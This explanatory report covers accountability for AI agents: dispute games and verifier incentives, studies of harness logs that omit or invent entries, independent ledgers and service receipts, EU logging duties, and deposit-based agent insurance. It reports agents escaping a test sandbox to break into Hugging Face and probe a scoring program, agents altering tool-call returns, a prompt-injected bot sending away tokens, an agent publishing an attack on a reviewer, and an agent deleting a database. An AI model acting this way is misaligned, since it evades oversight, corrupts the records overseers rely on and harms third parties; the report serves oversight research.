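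All of this assumes that two honest companies get exactly the same result, which ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the answer to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different graphics processors split up long sums differently, so they round at different points and end up with slightly different models. The referee would then trace the disagreement to a step that both companies ran honestly, and rule against at least one of them. He could ignore small differences, but a cheat could then make small changes on purpose.

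Arun and colleagues instead wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every machine do the additions in the same order. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an A100 data-centre processor and 374 per cent longer on the less powerful T4. The client has to pay at least two companies, so the total would be about 3.3 times the normal price in the better case, which is still far less than a cryptographic proof would cost.

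The library handles only one processor per company and one numerical format, but large models train on many processors and often use less precise formats. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay the companies for taking part in disputes. The referee cannot yet run on Ethereum because Ethereum has no built-in support for this kind of arithmetic.

### When checking doesn't pay

One honest challenger is enough to defeat a false claim, but checking costs money. Landis describes the verifier's dilemma, in which nobody has a reason to check claims if none are false, because challengers are rewarded only for finding false ones. Once claimants know that nobody is checking, they can profit by cheating.

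Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, calculate how likely a false claim must be before a challenge is worthwhile. Their system handles claims for damage done by AI agents, but the calculation applies more widely. Let b be the claimant's deposit, r the challenger's deposit as a share of b, and c the cost of checking. If the claim is false, which has probability p, the challenger wins b. If it is true, he loses rb. He pays c either way, so he expects to gain:

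pb − (1 − p)rb − c

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the lowest probability at which a challenge pays:

p* = (r + c/b)/(1 + r)

If the two deposits are equal and checking costs 2 per cent of b, then r = 1, c/b = 0.02 and p* = 0.51. The challenger has to think the claim is more likely false than true. The table shows how p* changes with r and c/b.

| Challenger's deposit as a share of b (r) | Cost of checking as a share of b (c/b) | p* |
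|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

The formula describes someone who pays for a check and then challenges the claim while still unsure whether it is false. That may be realistic when the evidence is ambiguous. But if rerunning a program gives exactly the same result every time, a check shows whether the claim is false, and the challenger can challenge only false claims. He then never loses his deposit and expects to gain pb − c from checking. Checking is worthwhile once p exceeds c/b, which is 0.02 in the first row instead of 0.51, so reproducible results help the challenger as well as the referee.

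Even a threshold of 0.02 leaves some cheating. Suppose the claimant's deposit is 100, a check costs 2, and a false claim earns the claimant 50 if nobody challenges it. Cheating is profitable if the challenger checks fewer than one claim in three, and checking loses money if fewer than 2 per cent of claims are false. In the only stable outcome, 2 per cent of claims are false and the challenger checks a third of all claims at random, so about 1.3 per cent of all claims are false and go unchallenged. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) analyses a similar game between one claimant and one checker, in which the chance that a false claim succeeds rises with the cost of checking, and the checker never checks if the cost is too high.

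More challengers may not help if they must share the reward. If ten challengers check every claim and split the 100 equally, each earns 10 per false claim, so checking pays only if at least a fifth of claims are false.

### Ways of paying for checks

A larger deposit reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. If the claimant in the example deposits 1,000 instead of 100, only 0.2 per cent of claims need to be false for checking to be profitable, and the challenger checks fewer than one claim in twenty. Like Becker and Stigler's entrance fee, a larger deposit also shuts out poorer claimants. Lowering the challenger's deposit makes doubtful claims easier to challenge, but Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that it also makes harassment cheaper.

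A cheat can also try to recover his deposit by challenging himself. If he sees that someone has detected his cheating, he can enter a challenge under another name and collect the reward before the real challenger does. Destroying part of the forfeited deposit would ensure that he loses something, but it would leave less for honest challengers. A rollup could keep their reward the same by requiring a larger deposit.

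Another approach is to pay people for checking, whether or not they find an error. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* considers appointing a special group of challengers, but an attacker could then get a false claim accepted by bribing or disabling that group. The paper concludes that rollups need to reward checking itself or punish people who fail to check. It is hard to know who has checked, since a challenger who approves every claim without checking will nearly always be right.

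Truebit's designers, Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner, proposed testing challengers with deliberate errors. The system requires a wrong answer at random times, and a challenger who catches it wins a prize. In the example, if 3 per cent of claims are deliberately false and the prize is 100, a challenger expects to earn 3 from a check that costs 2. Checking is then profitable even if every claimant is otherwise honest, and a challenger who approves every claim never earns a prize. This is the most convincing of the remedies because it directly addresses the shortage of errors to find. But someone has to pay the prizes, which here average 3 per claim, more than the cost of checking each claim once.

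Businesses with money in a rollup have a reason to check claims even without a prize, because they could lose that money if a false claim succeeds. Google and Cloudflare similarly had reasons to read the certificate logs for their own domains. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* predicts that some of these businesses will act as challengers, but that constant checking probably won't be worthwhile for them. Each can also leave the work to the others. Businesses are more likely to check a large rollup, where a single false claim could cost them millions, than a small one. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that, in their own system, claims of low value or of a kind that few people follow will remain exposed until a market pays challengers to check them.

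## Who writes an AI agent's record

Anyone who questions an AI agent's conduct has to rely on records from the time, which in most cases the agent's own side wrote. When two companies disagree about a calculation, a referee can run the disputed step again, but nobody can rerun an email that an agent sent last month or a payment it made.

### How an agent's actions reach the log

A language model only produces text, so it acts through a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or an email account. If the model's reply contains a tool call, a request to use one of these tools, the harness carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes. The harness also writes the log, which usually contains the model's replies, the tool calls and the results. The operator, who runs the agent, chooses the harness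 and keeps the log. A principal who reads that log relies on the operator's record, much as the landlord relies on his manager's list of repairs.

The log can have gaps even if nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, for this or a similar reason. The logs looked complete, and they noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

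The paper also reports an audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the software itself, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. An AI model did the audit and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found no checkable record. No human rechecked these verdicts, and the audit covers only software with public source code, so it leaves out products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

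Adding a hash chain to such a log would not solve the problem. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, another programming harness, and made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

### What a reader can tell from the log

To test whether an attentive reader would still notice that something is wrong, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks twice each, for a total of 140 runs with the model Claude Sonnet 5. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. They later added 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

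Three AI models and a group of human volunteers then read the logs, which helped them work out what had gone wrong. Claude named the fault in 91 per cent of the original runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent and DeepSeek in 81 per cent. Given only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17 per cent.

The models were worse at judging their own evidence. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind each answer and to label the quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical check found that 69 per cent of Claude's quotations did, as did 41 per cent of Gemini's and 48 per cent of DeepSeek's. Compared with this check, the models overstated the shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points respectively. Even the check was lenient, because it counted tool results that the harness itself had filed.

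For the main test, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy, either removing an item, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. They made the changes hard enough to spot that a strong AI model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Each reader then saw one log at a time and said whether anyone had altered it.

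The last two columns of the table show the penalty condition applied to the results, assuming that an altered log hides misconduct worth 100 to the agent and that the principal penalises every log the reader flags.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 227 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 233 | 98 |
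| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 345 | 69 |
| Majority of three volunteers | 37% | 10% | 370 | 37 |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean logs. Deterrence therefore requires about the same penalty with Gemini as with Claude, but an honest agent loses nearly nine times as much. The volunteers did worst. Any of these readers can still deter an agent, but only if the agent can bear a penalty of more than twice what it gains.

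Missing replies were harder to detect than invented sentences. Dai and colleagues showed Claude and DeepSeek the falsified aider logs, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest logs. A penalty based on DeepSeek's answers would have fallen more often on honest logs than on logs with a missing reply, though the samples are too small to generalize from. Claude flagged all 14 logs with invented sentences, and DeepSeek flagged 11.

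### A second record outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues kept a second record of both activities. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent ran, recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file it changed. The harness could not write to this second record, which they call the ledger.

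A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's log, so the check did not depend on anyone's judgement of what looked suspicious. The harness had left out any item that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten any item that appeared only in the log.

The fairest test used the GPT-5.5 runs, because Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules for the comparison before any of those logs existed. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs, although it correctly reported calls that SWE-agent had dropped in 15 of them. At those rates, a penalty of about 103 would deter an agent that stood to gain 100 by altering a log, and honest agents would not be penalized.

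An earlier test on the DeepSeek runs found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms are harder to assess. With the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had specified in advance, the program flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of the flagged logs contained a final tool result that the harness had no reason to send to the model. Dai and colleagues added more exceptions after reading the logs, and the program then flagged only one clean log.

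Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts. Copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log worked in all 35 attempts, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. They then changed one line of the program so that each item in the ledger could support only one entry in the log, and the model failed in all 50 of its next attempts.

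A harness can also give false information to the model it runs. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the false result entered both the record of messages and the log. But the sandbox had also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

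All these results depend on whoever runs the sandbox being honest. In practice that may be the operator, who could edit the ledger and the log together. The company that supplies the model usually has its own copy of the messages, and in the GPT-5.5 runs all 708 of the supplier's copies matched the ledger exactly. An auditor who obtains these copies can check what the model received and replied without trusting the operator. But the copies don't show which programs the harness ran, and they aren't independent if the supplier is also the operator.

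The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for days. It does provide good evidence that an outside record helps more than a better reader does. Giving the AI readers the ledger along with the log did not make them better at naming the fault. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether the ledger would have helped the readers find more alterations.

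### What an agent's own log cannot prove

Readers of the aider logs failed to notice that replies were missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that for some claims even a perfect reader would fail. Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, the firm has to specify the exact policy, the emails and dates it covers, the records that would settle the matter, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can then be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

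The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from someone's account, that person gave it.

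A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. Suppose the claim is that every email an agent sent was approved, and the agent's log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a sound rule has to answer "undecidable".

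The same argument applies to any log of good conduct, even a signed and hash-chained one, because the agent could always have left an action out, so no sound rule can certify compliance from the agent's own log. An independent record helps only if a violation would have shown up in it.

It takes much less to refute the claim, because one email sent without approval makes it false, whatever else is missing from the records. But to show that an email had no approval, the auditor needs a complete list of approvals for the relevant time. In one of Zhao's cases, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation for an email to a press address, but the server that issues approvals had none on file. If the server's log is complete, that email alone refutes the claim for the whole month. In another case, the firm had lost an hour of the server's log, so the missing approval didn't show that the email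 was sent without one.

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is generous, since any harness could be made to do what aider did. Dropping that assumption would not make an agent's log any more useful for certifying compliance, because both histories would still be possible, but it would weaken some refutations. In the press case, the agent's own entry helps show that the agent sent the email, but an operator who could invent entries might blame the agent for an email an employee had sent.

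### Four emails delivered, three logged

Zhao also considers a case in which an independent record reveals a gap but does not explain it. The mail gateway shows that four external emails with attachments left the agent's account. The agent's log lists three, and its signatures and hash chain verify. The approval server has no record matching the fourth email.

An auditor might conclude that the agent broke the policy and hid it. But a person may have used the same account. If the three logged emails all had approval, at least two histories fit the records:

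| | An employee sent the fourth email | The agent sent the fourth email |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the agent's log | 3 | 3 |
| Emails in the gateway's log | 4 | 4 |
| Approvals on the server | 3 | 3 |
| Emails the agent sent without approval | 0 | 1 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? | Yes | No |

All three records are the same in both columns, so the verdict is undecidable. The firm could avoid this by having the gateway record which program sent each email. If the gateway's record showed that the agent had sent the fourth email, and the server's log of approvals was complete, the claim would be false. Zhao made up these cases for teaching and did not test the method on real agents.

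A principal who never penalises an undecidable verdict gives guilty operators a reason to lose their records, but one who penalises it as heavily as a proven violation also punishes honest operators whose disks fail. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separate from the verdict on the claim. The principal could then charge a modest penalty for the lost log, much as Ethereum penalises validators for missed votes regardless of the cause.

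### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI supplied the models and ran the agents, so its copies of their messages were not an independent record. But the agents also left traces on other companies' systems.

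On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customer data. OpenAI had records of its agents' runs but, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, did not connect them with the attack until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Each company had part of the evidence, and the link became clear only when they shared what they knew.

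Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attacking agent took between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It worked from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agent had used. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, and Hugging Face remarked on how much evidence defenders now have to interpret. It inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to OpenAI's test.

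Outside investigators later reached a different view of the motive in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. In their view, the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal its answers.

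METR had better evidence of motive because it could read what the agents wrote as they planned the attack. A list of an intruder's actions would look much the same under either explanation. Still, an agent writes the reasoning in its own transcript, so that reasoning does not prove why the agent acted.

Some things remained uncertain even with this much access:

- Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the messages that passed through the same internal system, a figure METR did not check carefully.
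- The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them.
- Many transcripts lacked small pieces, often because the agent's environment had reset.
- The investigators could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Agents sometimes alter records within their reach, which gave the investigators another reason for caution.

OpenAI also decided which records the investigators saw. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators expanded and revised their findings considerably after OpenAI provided a broader set. METR took no payment and says OpenAI was forthcoming, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. An operator with more to hide could have stopped after the first batch.

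As with the certificates for 1.1.1.1, the evidence existed well before anyone acted on it. Before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The technical report states that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But the models were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

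### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Hugging Face and OpenAI had to piece together what happened after the damage. A company that receives requests from an agent could instead record each one as it arrives. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for this called Sello. The paper is a draft by one independent researcher, dated 30 May 2026. The protocol has six steps:

1. The agent's owner gives it a signed token that authorises it to act and contains the owner's public encryption key.
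2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service, such as a shop or a database.
3. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
4. The service writes a receipt that states the type of action, the result and the time, along with hashes of the request and the response.
5. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log like those for web certificates, with outside witnesses.
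6. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its operator cannot forge a receipt without a service's private key. They also cannot divert receipts by substituting another encryption key, because that would invalidate the signature on the token. These safeguards protect the owner even if the operator is dishonest, whereas the ledger in the Hearsay tests relied on an honest operator.

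A receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte, and creating one took about half a millisecond on Figuera's laptop. That time excludes sending it to a real log, which Figuera did not measure.

Outsiders can see that a service issued a receipt for a certain token, but not what the agent did. An owner can discover that an operator has cheated him, but the operator's next customer will not know unless the owner reports it. The Maghribi traders' letters, by contrast, warned merchants who had not yet lost anything.

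Sello also can't show that the set of receipts is complete. An agent that works only with local files, or with services that don't use the protocol, leaves no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it did anything. An agent that breaks into a service with stolen credentials wouldn't leave any either, because it has no reason to present its owner's token. Figuera suggests that certain services could send the owner regular signals, so that a gap would be suspicious, but has not worked out how to stop an operator from blocking those signals.

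Receipts can also go missing after a service has issued them. If the log holds twenty receipts for a token and its operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or have services submit each receipt to several logs. Figuera also mentions signed search results, in which the log's operator vouches that nothing is missing, giving the owner proof of a lie if the missing receipts later turned up.

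A dishonest service can sign a receipt for something that never happened. If the real action would have involved several services, missing receipts from the others may point to the lie, but they don't prove it. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. A service may also have its own reasons to lie. For example, a service that overcharged an agent could benefit from a receipt showing that the agent agreed to the price.

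The most serious obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs because browsers reject unlogged ones, but no company has that kind of control over the services that AI agents use. Figuera suggests that payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without receipts, or that customers might pay more for services that issue them. Payment systems seem more promising, because a few large ones could impose the requirement on many services at once. Figuera also raises the possibility of regulation.

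### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that, after an amendment in July 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. According to Figuera, Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such systems to keep the logs for six months. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to.

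Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who should write them. A log written entirely by the harness could apparently meet its requirement for automatic recording. Zhao proposes guidance that each deployment should name a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely compare the two records.

Current recommendations mostly leave the log with the agent's developers and the organisations that deploy it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research and agent risk management, assign the logging system to the developers and the protection of the logs to the deploying organisations. They also say that continuous monitoring should run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. But they would allow the agent's developer to build that monitoring, so it might not be independent of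 the company responsible for the agent.

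## Deposits behind AI agents' promises

A record of what an AI agent did doesn't compensate anyone the agent harmed. Customers can count on little compensation, according to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the company's chief executive promised a refund, but only out of goodwill.

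In two prototypes from autumn 2026, the provider (the company that builds and runs the agent) deposits money in advance. Verifiable Agent Insurance pays the user a fixed sum when the agent breaks a promise. Recourse repairs the damage first and pays for what remains. In both cases the provider loses the money, and it is disputed whether that changes how the model behaves.

### One claim, from promise to payout

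Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University use the example of an email assistant that may write only to people on a list, which contains only Alice. The provider deposits a reserve of 1 ETH in a smart contract on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, and sets the payout for a broken promise at 0.1 ETH. The contract records the payout amount and hashes of both the list and the short program that checks emails against it. The provider therefore can't add a name to the list without registering a new promise.

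When a user starts a session, software in the agent's harness begins recording each tool call, its result and any permission the user gives. After every entry, it signs a hash of the whole log so far and sends the signed hash to the user's program. Before each tool call, it also signs an announcement of the call and waits for the user's program to store it. Otherwise the provider could run a call and never sign the entry. The software also puts a hash on the ledger, by default after every ten entries or 30 seconds. The log itself stays with the provider because it may contain private data.

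If the assistant writes to Bob, the user has to notice this himself. He then files a claim with his latest signed hash and a bond, and the contract sets aside 0.1 ETH. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with every hash and runs the checking program. If the log matches and contains the email to Bob, the contract pays the user the 0.1 ETH and returns his bond. If the log matches but contains no such email, the provider gets the bond.

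The user also wins if the provider sends no log or one that doesn't match the hashes. Zhao would treat a lost log as a separate, lesser failure, but here it costs the provider the full payout. This is hard on an honest provider whose disk has failed, though it means that nobody gains by losing an incriminating log.

Hua and colleagues tested 16 claims on Base's live network. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from its log before any hash reached the ledger. Of those two, only the claim that came with a signed hash succeeded. Filing a claim cost about half a cent in network fees.

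Ten successful claims empty the reserve. An eleventh user can still win a verdict but isn't paid until someone adds to the deposit, which the provider isn't required to do. A promise also pays out only once per session, so an assistant that writes to a hundred strangers in one session costs its provider no more than one that writes only to Bob. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy would be a payout that rises with the number of emails, but the prototype has one fixed payout per promise and includes no method for choosing its size.

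### Objective and subjective promises

The checking program works only for what Hua and colleagues call objective promises, which a formal rule can test against the log. Their example is a promise never to send money to account 183509. A promise never to send money to people the user dislikes is subjective, because someone has to interpret it.

The same promise can be objective for one agent and subjective for another. If the harness has an approval button, the log records whether the user agreed to a particular purchase. But if the user typed "fine, go ahead" in a long conversation, a program can't reliably tell what he agreed to.

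Hua and colleagues examined nine reported incidents to see which a promise could have covered. In one, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in a Morse-code message, and a bot with its own cryptocurrency wallet sent him tokens worth about $150,000. A promise to pay only approved recipients would have settled that case, regardless of how the attacker had persuaded the bot. In another, a volunteer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him. The log could contain the whole article, but no program could determine whether it was defamatory.

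Shell commands are an intermediate case. One coding agent misread a variable and erased a user's home directory. A promise can require the user to approve each exact command, but the log doesn't show which files a command will delete, and the user may approve it without knowing.

### How many violations the program found

Hua and colleagues measured how often this kind of checking works by running it on logs from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. AgentDojo plants hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, such as an order to send money to an attacker. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy. In ClawsBench, agents do office work such as sharing documents. Hua and colleagues also changed the τ³-bench and ClawsBench harnesses to produce better-structured records, for example by giving the agent a tool that asks for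 approval and logs the answer separately from the conversation.

The last column of the table applies the penalty condition for a gain of 100. It assumes that every false alarm and every violation the program can detect leads to a payout.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, original records | Detected, better records | False alarms (original; better) | Smallest penalty that deters (original; better) |
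|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | not tested | 8%; – | 117; – |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% | 2%; 2% | 625; 173 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 38% | 38% | 6%; 10% | 316; 361 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7%; 7.4% | 176; 138 |

The pooled figures mostly reflect the mix of benchmarks. AgentDojo supplies 60 per cent of the runs with a violation, and the pooled figure for better records also includes its original result. Giving each benchmark equal weight would lower the overall detection rates to about 50 and 64 per cent.

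AgentDojo also suits the method unusually well, because an attacker typically needs the agent to contact a new recipient, which a list of permitted recipients catches. One of the promises banned a specific phishing link, which a real provider could hardly have known in advance. In customer service, the agent often broke its promise by changing a booking without the customer's agreement, and the original records showed that agreement only in the text of the conversation. Recording approvals separately accounts for most of the improvement on τ³-bench. In 81 of the runs the program still missed, it would have needed to check whether the agent's statements to the customer were based on anything the customer had said or the tools had returned.

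The ClawsBench row is very weak evidence of how well the program catches violations. Three AI models decided by majority which runs contained a violation, and two people checked 30 of the runs. The people found five violations in that sample, and the models had found only one of those five. The real number of violations was therefore probably well above eight, and nobody knows what share of them the program would have caught.

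Most false alarms came from permissions that existed only in conversation. One user gave the agent his wife's address and asked it to email her hotel details. The program flagged the email because her address wasn't on the list. In a deployed system, that user could claim 0.1 ETH for an email he had asked for.

Better records may also be bad for the provider. GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the two models tested on τ³-bench, broke the policy in 123 of 164 runs. The program detected 20 of those violations with the original records and 77 with the better ones. If a single promise covered the whole policy and every detected violation led to a claim, a reserve of 1 ETH would last for about 82 sessions with the original records and only 21 with the better ones. A provider that chooses its own record format therefore has reason to keep the worse one, unless its customers know enough to insist on the better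 one.

### Ways for a provider to keep its deposit

The scheme assumes that the provider has installed unmodified recording software at every point where the agent can use a tool, and that the entries are true when the software writes them. The hashes only prevent later changes. If a provider made its harness behave as aider did in Dai and colleagues' tests, it could leave out an email before hashing anything, and every check would still succeed.

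Hua and colleagues also assume that the agent can't interfere with the recording, though they mention evidence that it might try. METR's investigators reviewed transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 per cent of them. Sub-delegation is another gap, because an email assistant could pass the task to a second agent that has no recorder, and the log would contain no email.

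The verifier has to be honest too. Hua and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could replace it. The proof would show, without revealing the log, that someone ran the right program on the right log. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't address false entries in the log.

Even with accurate records and an honest verifier, a provider could recover its own deposit by filing claims against itself. Suppose it learns that its assistant has been writing to strangers in hundreds of sessions. Before the users find out, it opens ten sessions under other names, provokes the same mistake in each and files ten valid claims. The contract pays out the whole 1 ETH and returns the provider's bonds, and the provider loses only a few cents in fees. Users who file later have to wait in a queue because the reserve is empty. Claims are funded in the order they are filed, so anyone who filed before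 the provider keeps their place.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that anyone can see when a reserve has been drained, so a provider could drain it only once before losing its reputation. That may be enough for a well-known company, but a provider with no reputation to lose faces almost no penalty, since it can recover most of the deposit whenever it expects trouble. Destroying part of each payout would discourage this, but with the same drawback as in rollups.

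Users can also exploit the scheme. A user who tricks the assistant into writing to Bob has a valid claim, and Hua and colleagues accept this because an agent should keep its promises whatever it reads. The payout is therefore partly a reward for finding faults, but a provider with a model that is easily tricked could lose its reserve to people who were never harmed.

### Repairing first and paying for the rest

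Recourse, the system designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues, ties the payment to the damage. It divides an agent's actions into three classes:

- Reversible actions, such as editing a file with a saved history, need no payment because the agent's own software can undo them.
- Compensable actions can leave some loss after a repair, but the parties can agree in advance how to measure and cap it. Deleting too many rows from a database that has a recent backup is an example.
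- Excluded actions, such as leaking private data or making an irreversible transfer, can cause harm that nobody can repair or bound in advance. Recourse does not cover them and leaves them to human approval.

Before an agent may take a compensable action, its operator has to register a contract and lock up a deposit. The contract states what the agent may touch, how the operator will repair a mistake, which losses count, how to calculate the payment and what evidence will decide it. For example, if the agent deletes too many rows, the operator restores the backup, and the contract pays for the rows still missing and for the downtime, up to a cap of $1,000. Repairing first allows the payment to be calculated from the number of missing rows and the length of the downtime. If the contract took the deposit immediately, someone would have to estimate the damage.

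How a claim proceeds depends on who vouches for the evidence:

| Source of the evidence | Who can check it | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Anyone, by replaying the action | The contract pays unless someone challenges the claim |
| A signature from the infrastructure company, such as the database host | Anyone with that company's public key | The contract pays unless someone challenges the claim |
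| A signature from the operator's own software | Only people who trust the operator's key | An arbitrator decides |
| The claimant's own account | Whoever reviews the dispute | The contract's default rule applies |

This ranking applies Zhao's argument, since an operator's own log is never enough for an automatic payment. The automatic route relies on challengers, who act only if they think a claim is likely enough to be false. In a simulation where claimants exaggerated their losses and no challenger appeared, total losses were about five times as high as normal.

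If an agent deletes a table without permission and the backup restores everything, Recourse pays nothing, while Verifiable Agent Insurance could still charge the provider 0.1 ETH for acting without approval. That charge is closer to Polinsky and Shavell's penalty for using a substandard tank. Because a fixed payout doesn't require anyone to measure the harm, it can also cover a forbidden payment or a leaked document, which Recourse excludes. But 0.1 ETH may be far too little to compensate a user whose private files are now public.

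### Where the reduction in harm came from

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a simulated database with deliberately introduced faults. Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval ±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that checks permissions and repairs what it can but pays no compensation.

A good part of this reduction came from refusing risky actions, not from payments. In one comparison, the agent did 6,796 units of damage under the system without payments, which repaired 1,796 and left 5,000. Recourse refused some of the riskier actions, so the agent did only 5,464 units of damage. Recourse also repaired 1,796 units, paid for 1,198 and left 2,470. Refusals therefore accounted for 1,332 of the 2,530-unit reduction in remaining damage, and payments for 1,198. Some of the refused actions might have been useful, and the comparison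 doesn't count that loss.

Deposits may also be too small to pay every claim when many failures happen at once. A deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous claims but not sixteen. Simultaneous claims seem likely with AI agents because thousands of users may be running the same model, and an update that makes it more error-prone with databases would affect all of them. The 1 ETH reserve behind the email assistant has the same weakness.

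Bindschaedler and colleagues also connected Recourse to a real database program, a code repository and a store of cloud settings, all running on their own machine. The operator's own software signed all the evidence in these tests, so under Recourse's rules an arbitrator would have had to decide each claim. Automatic payment has yet to be tried with evidence from an independent infrastructure company.

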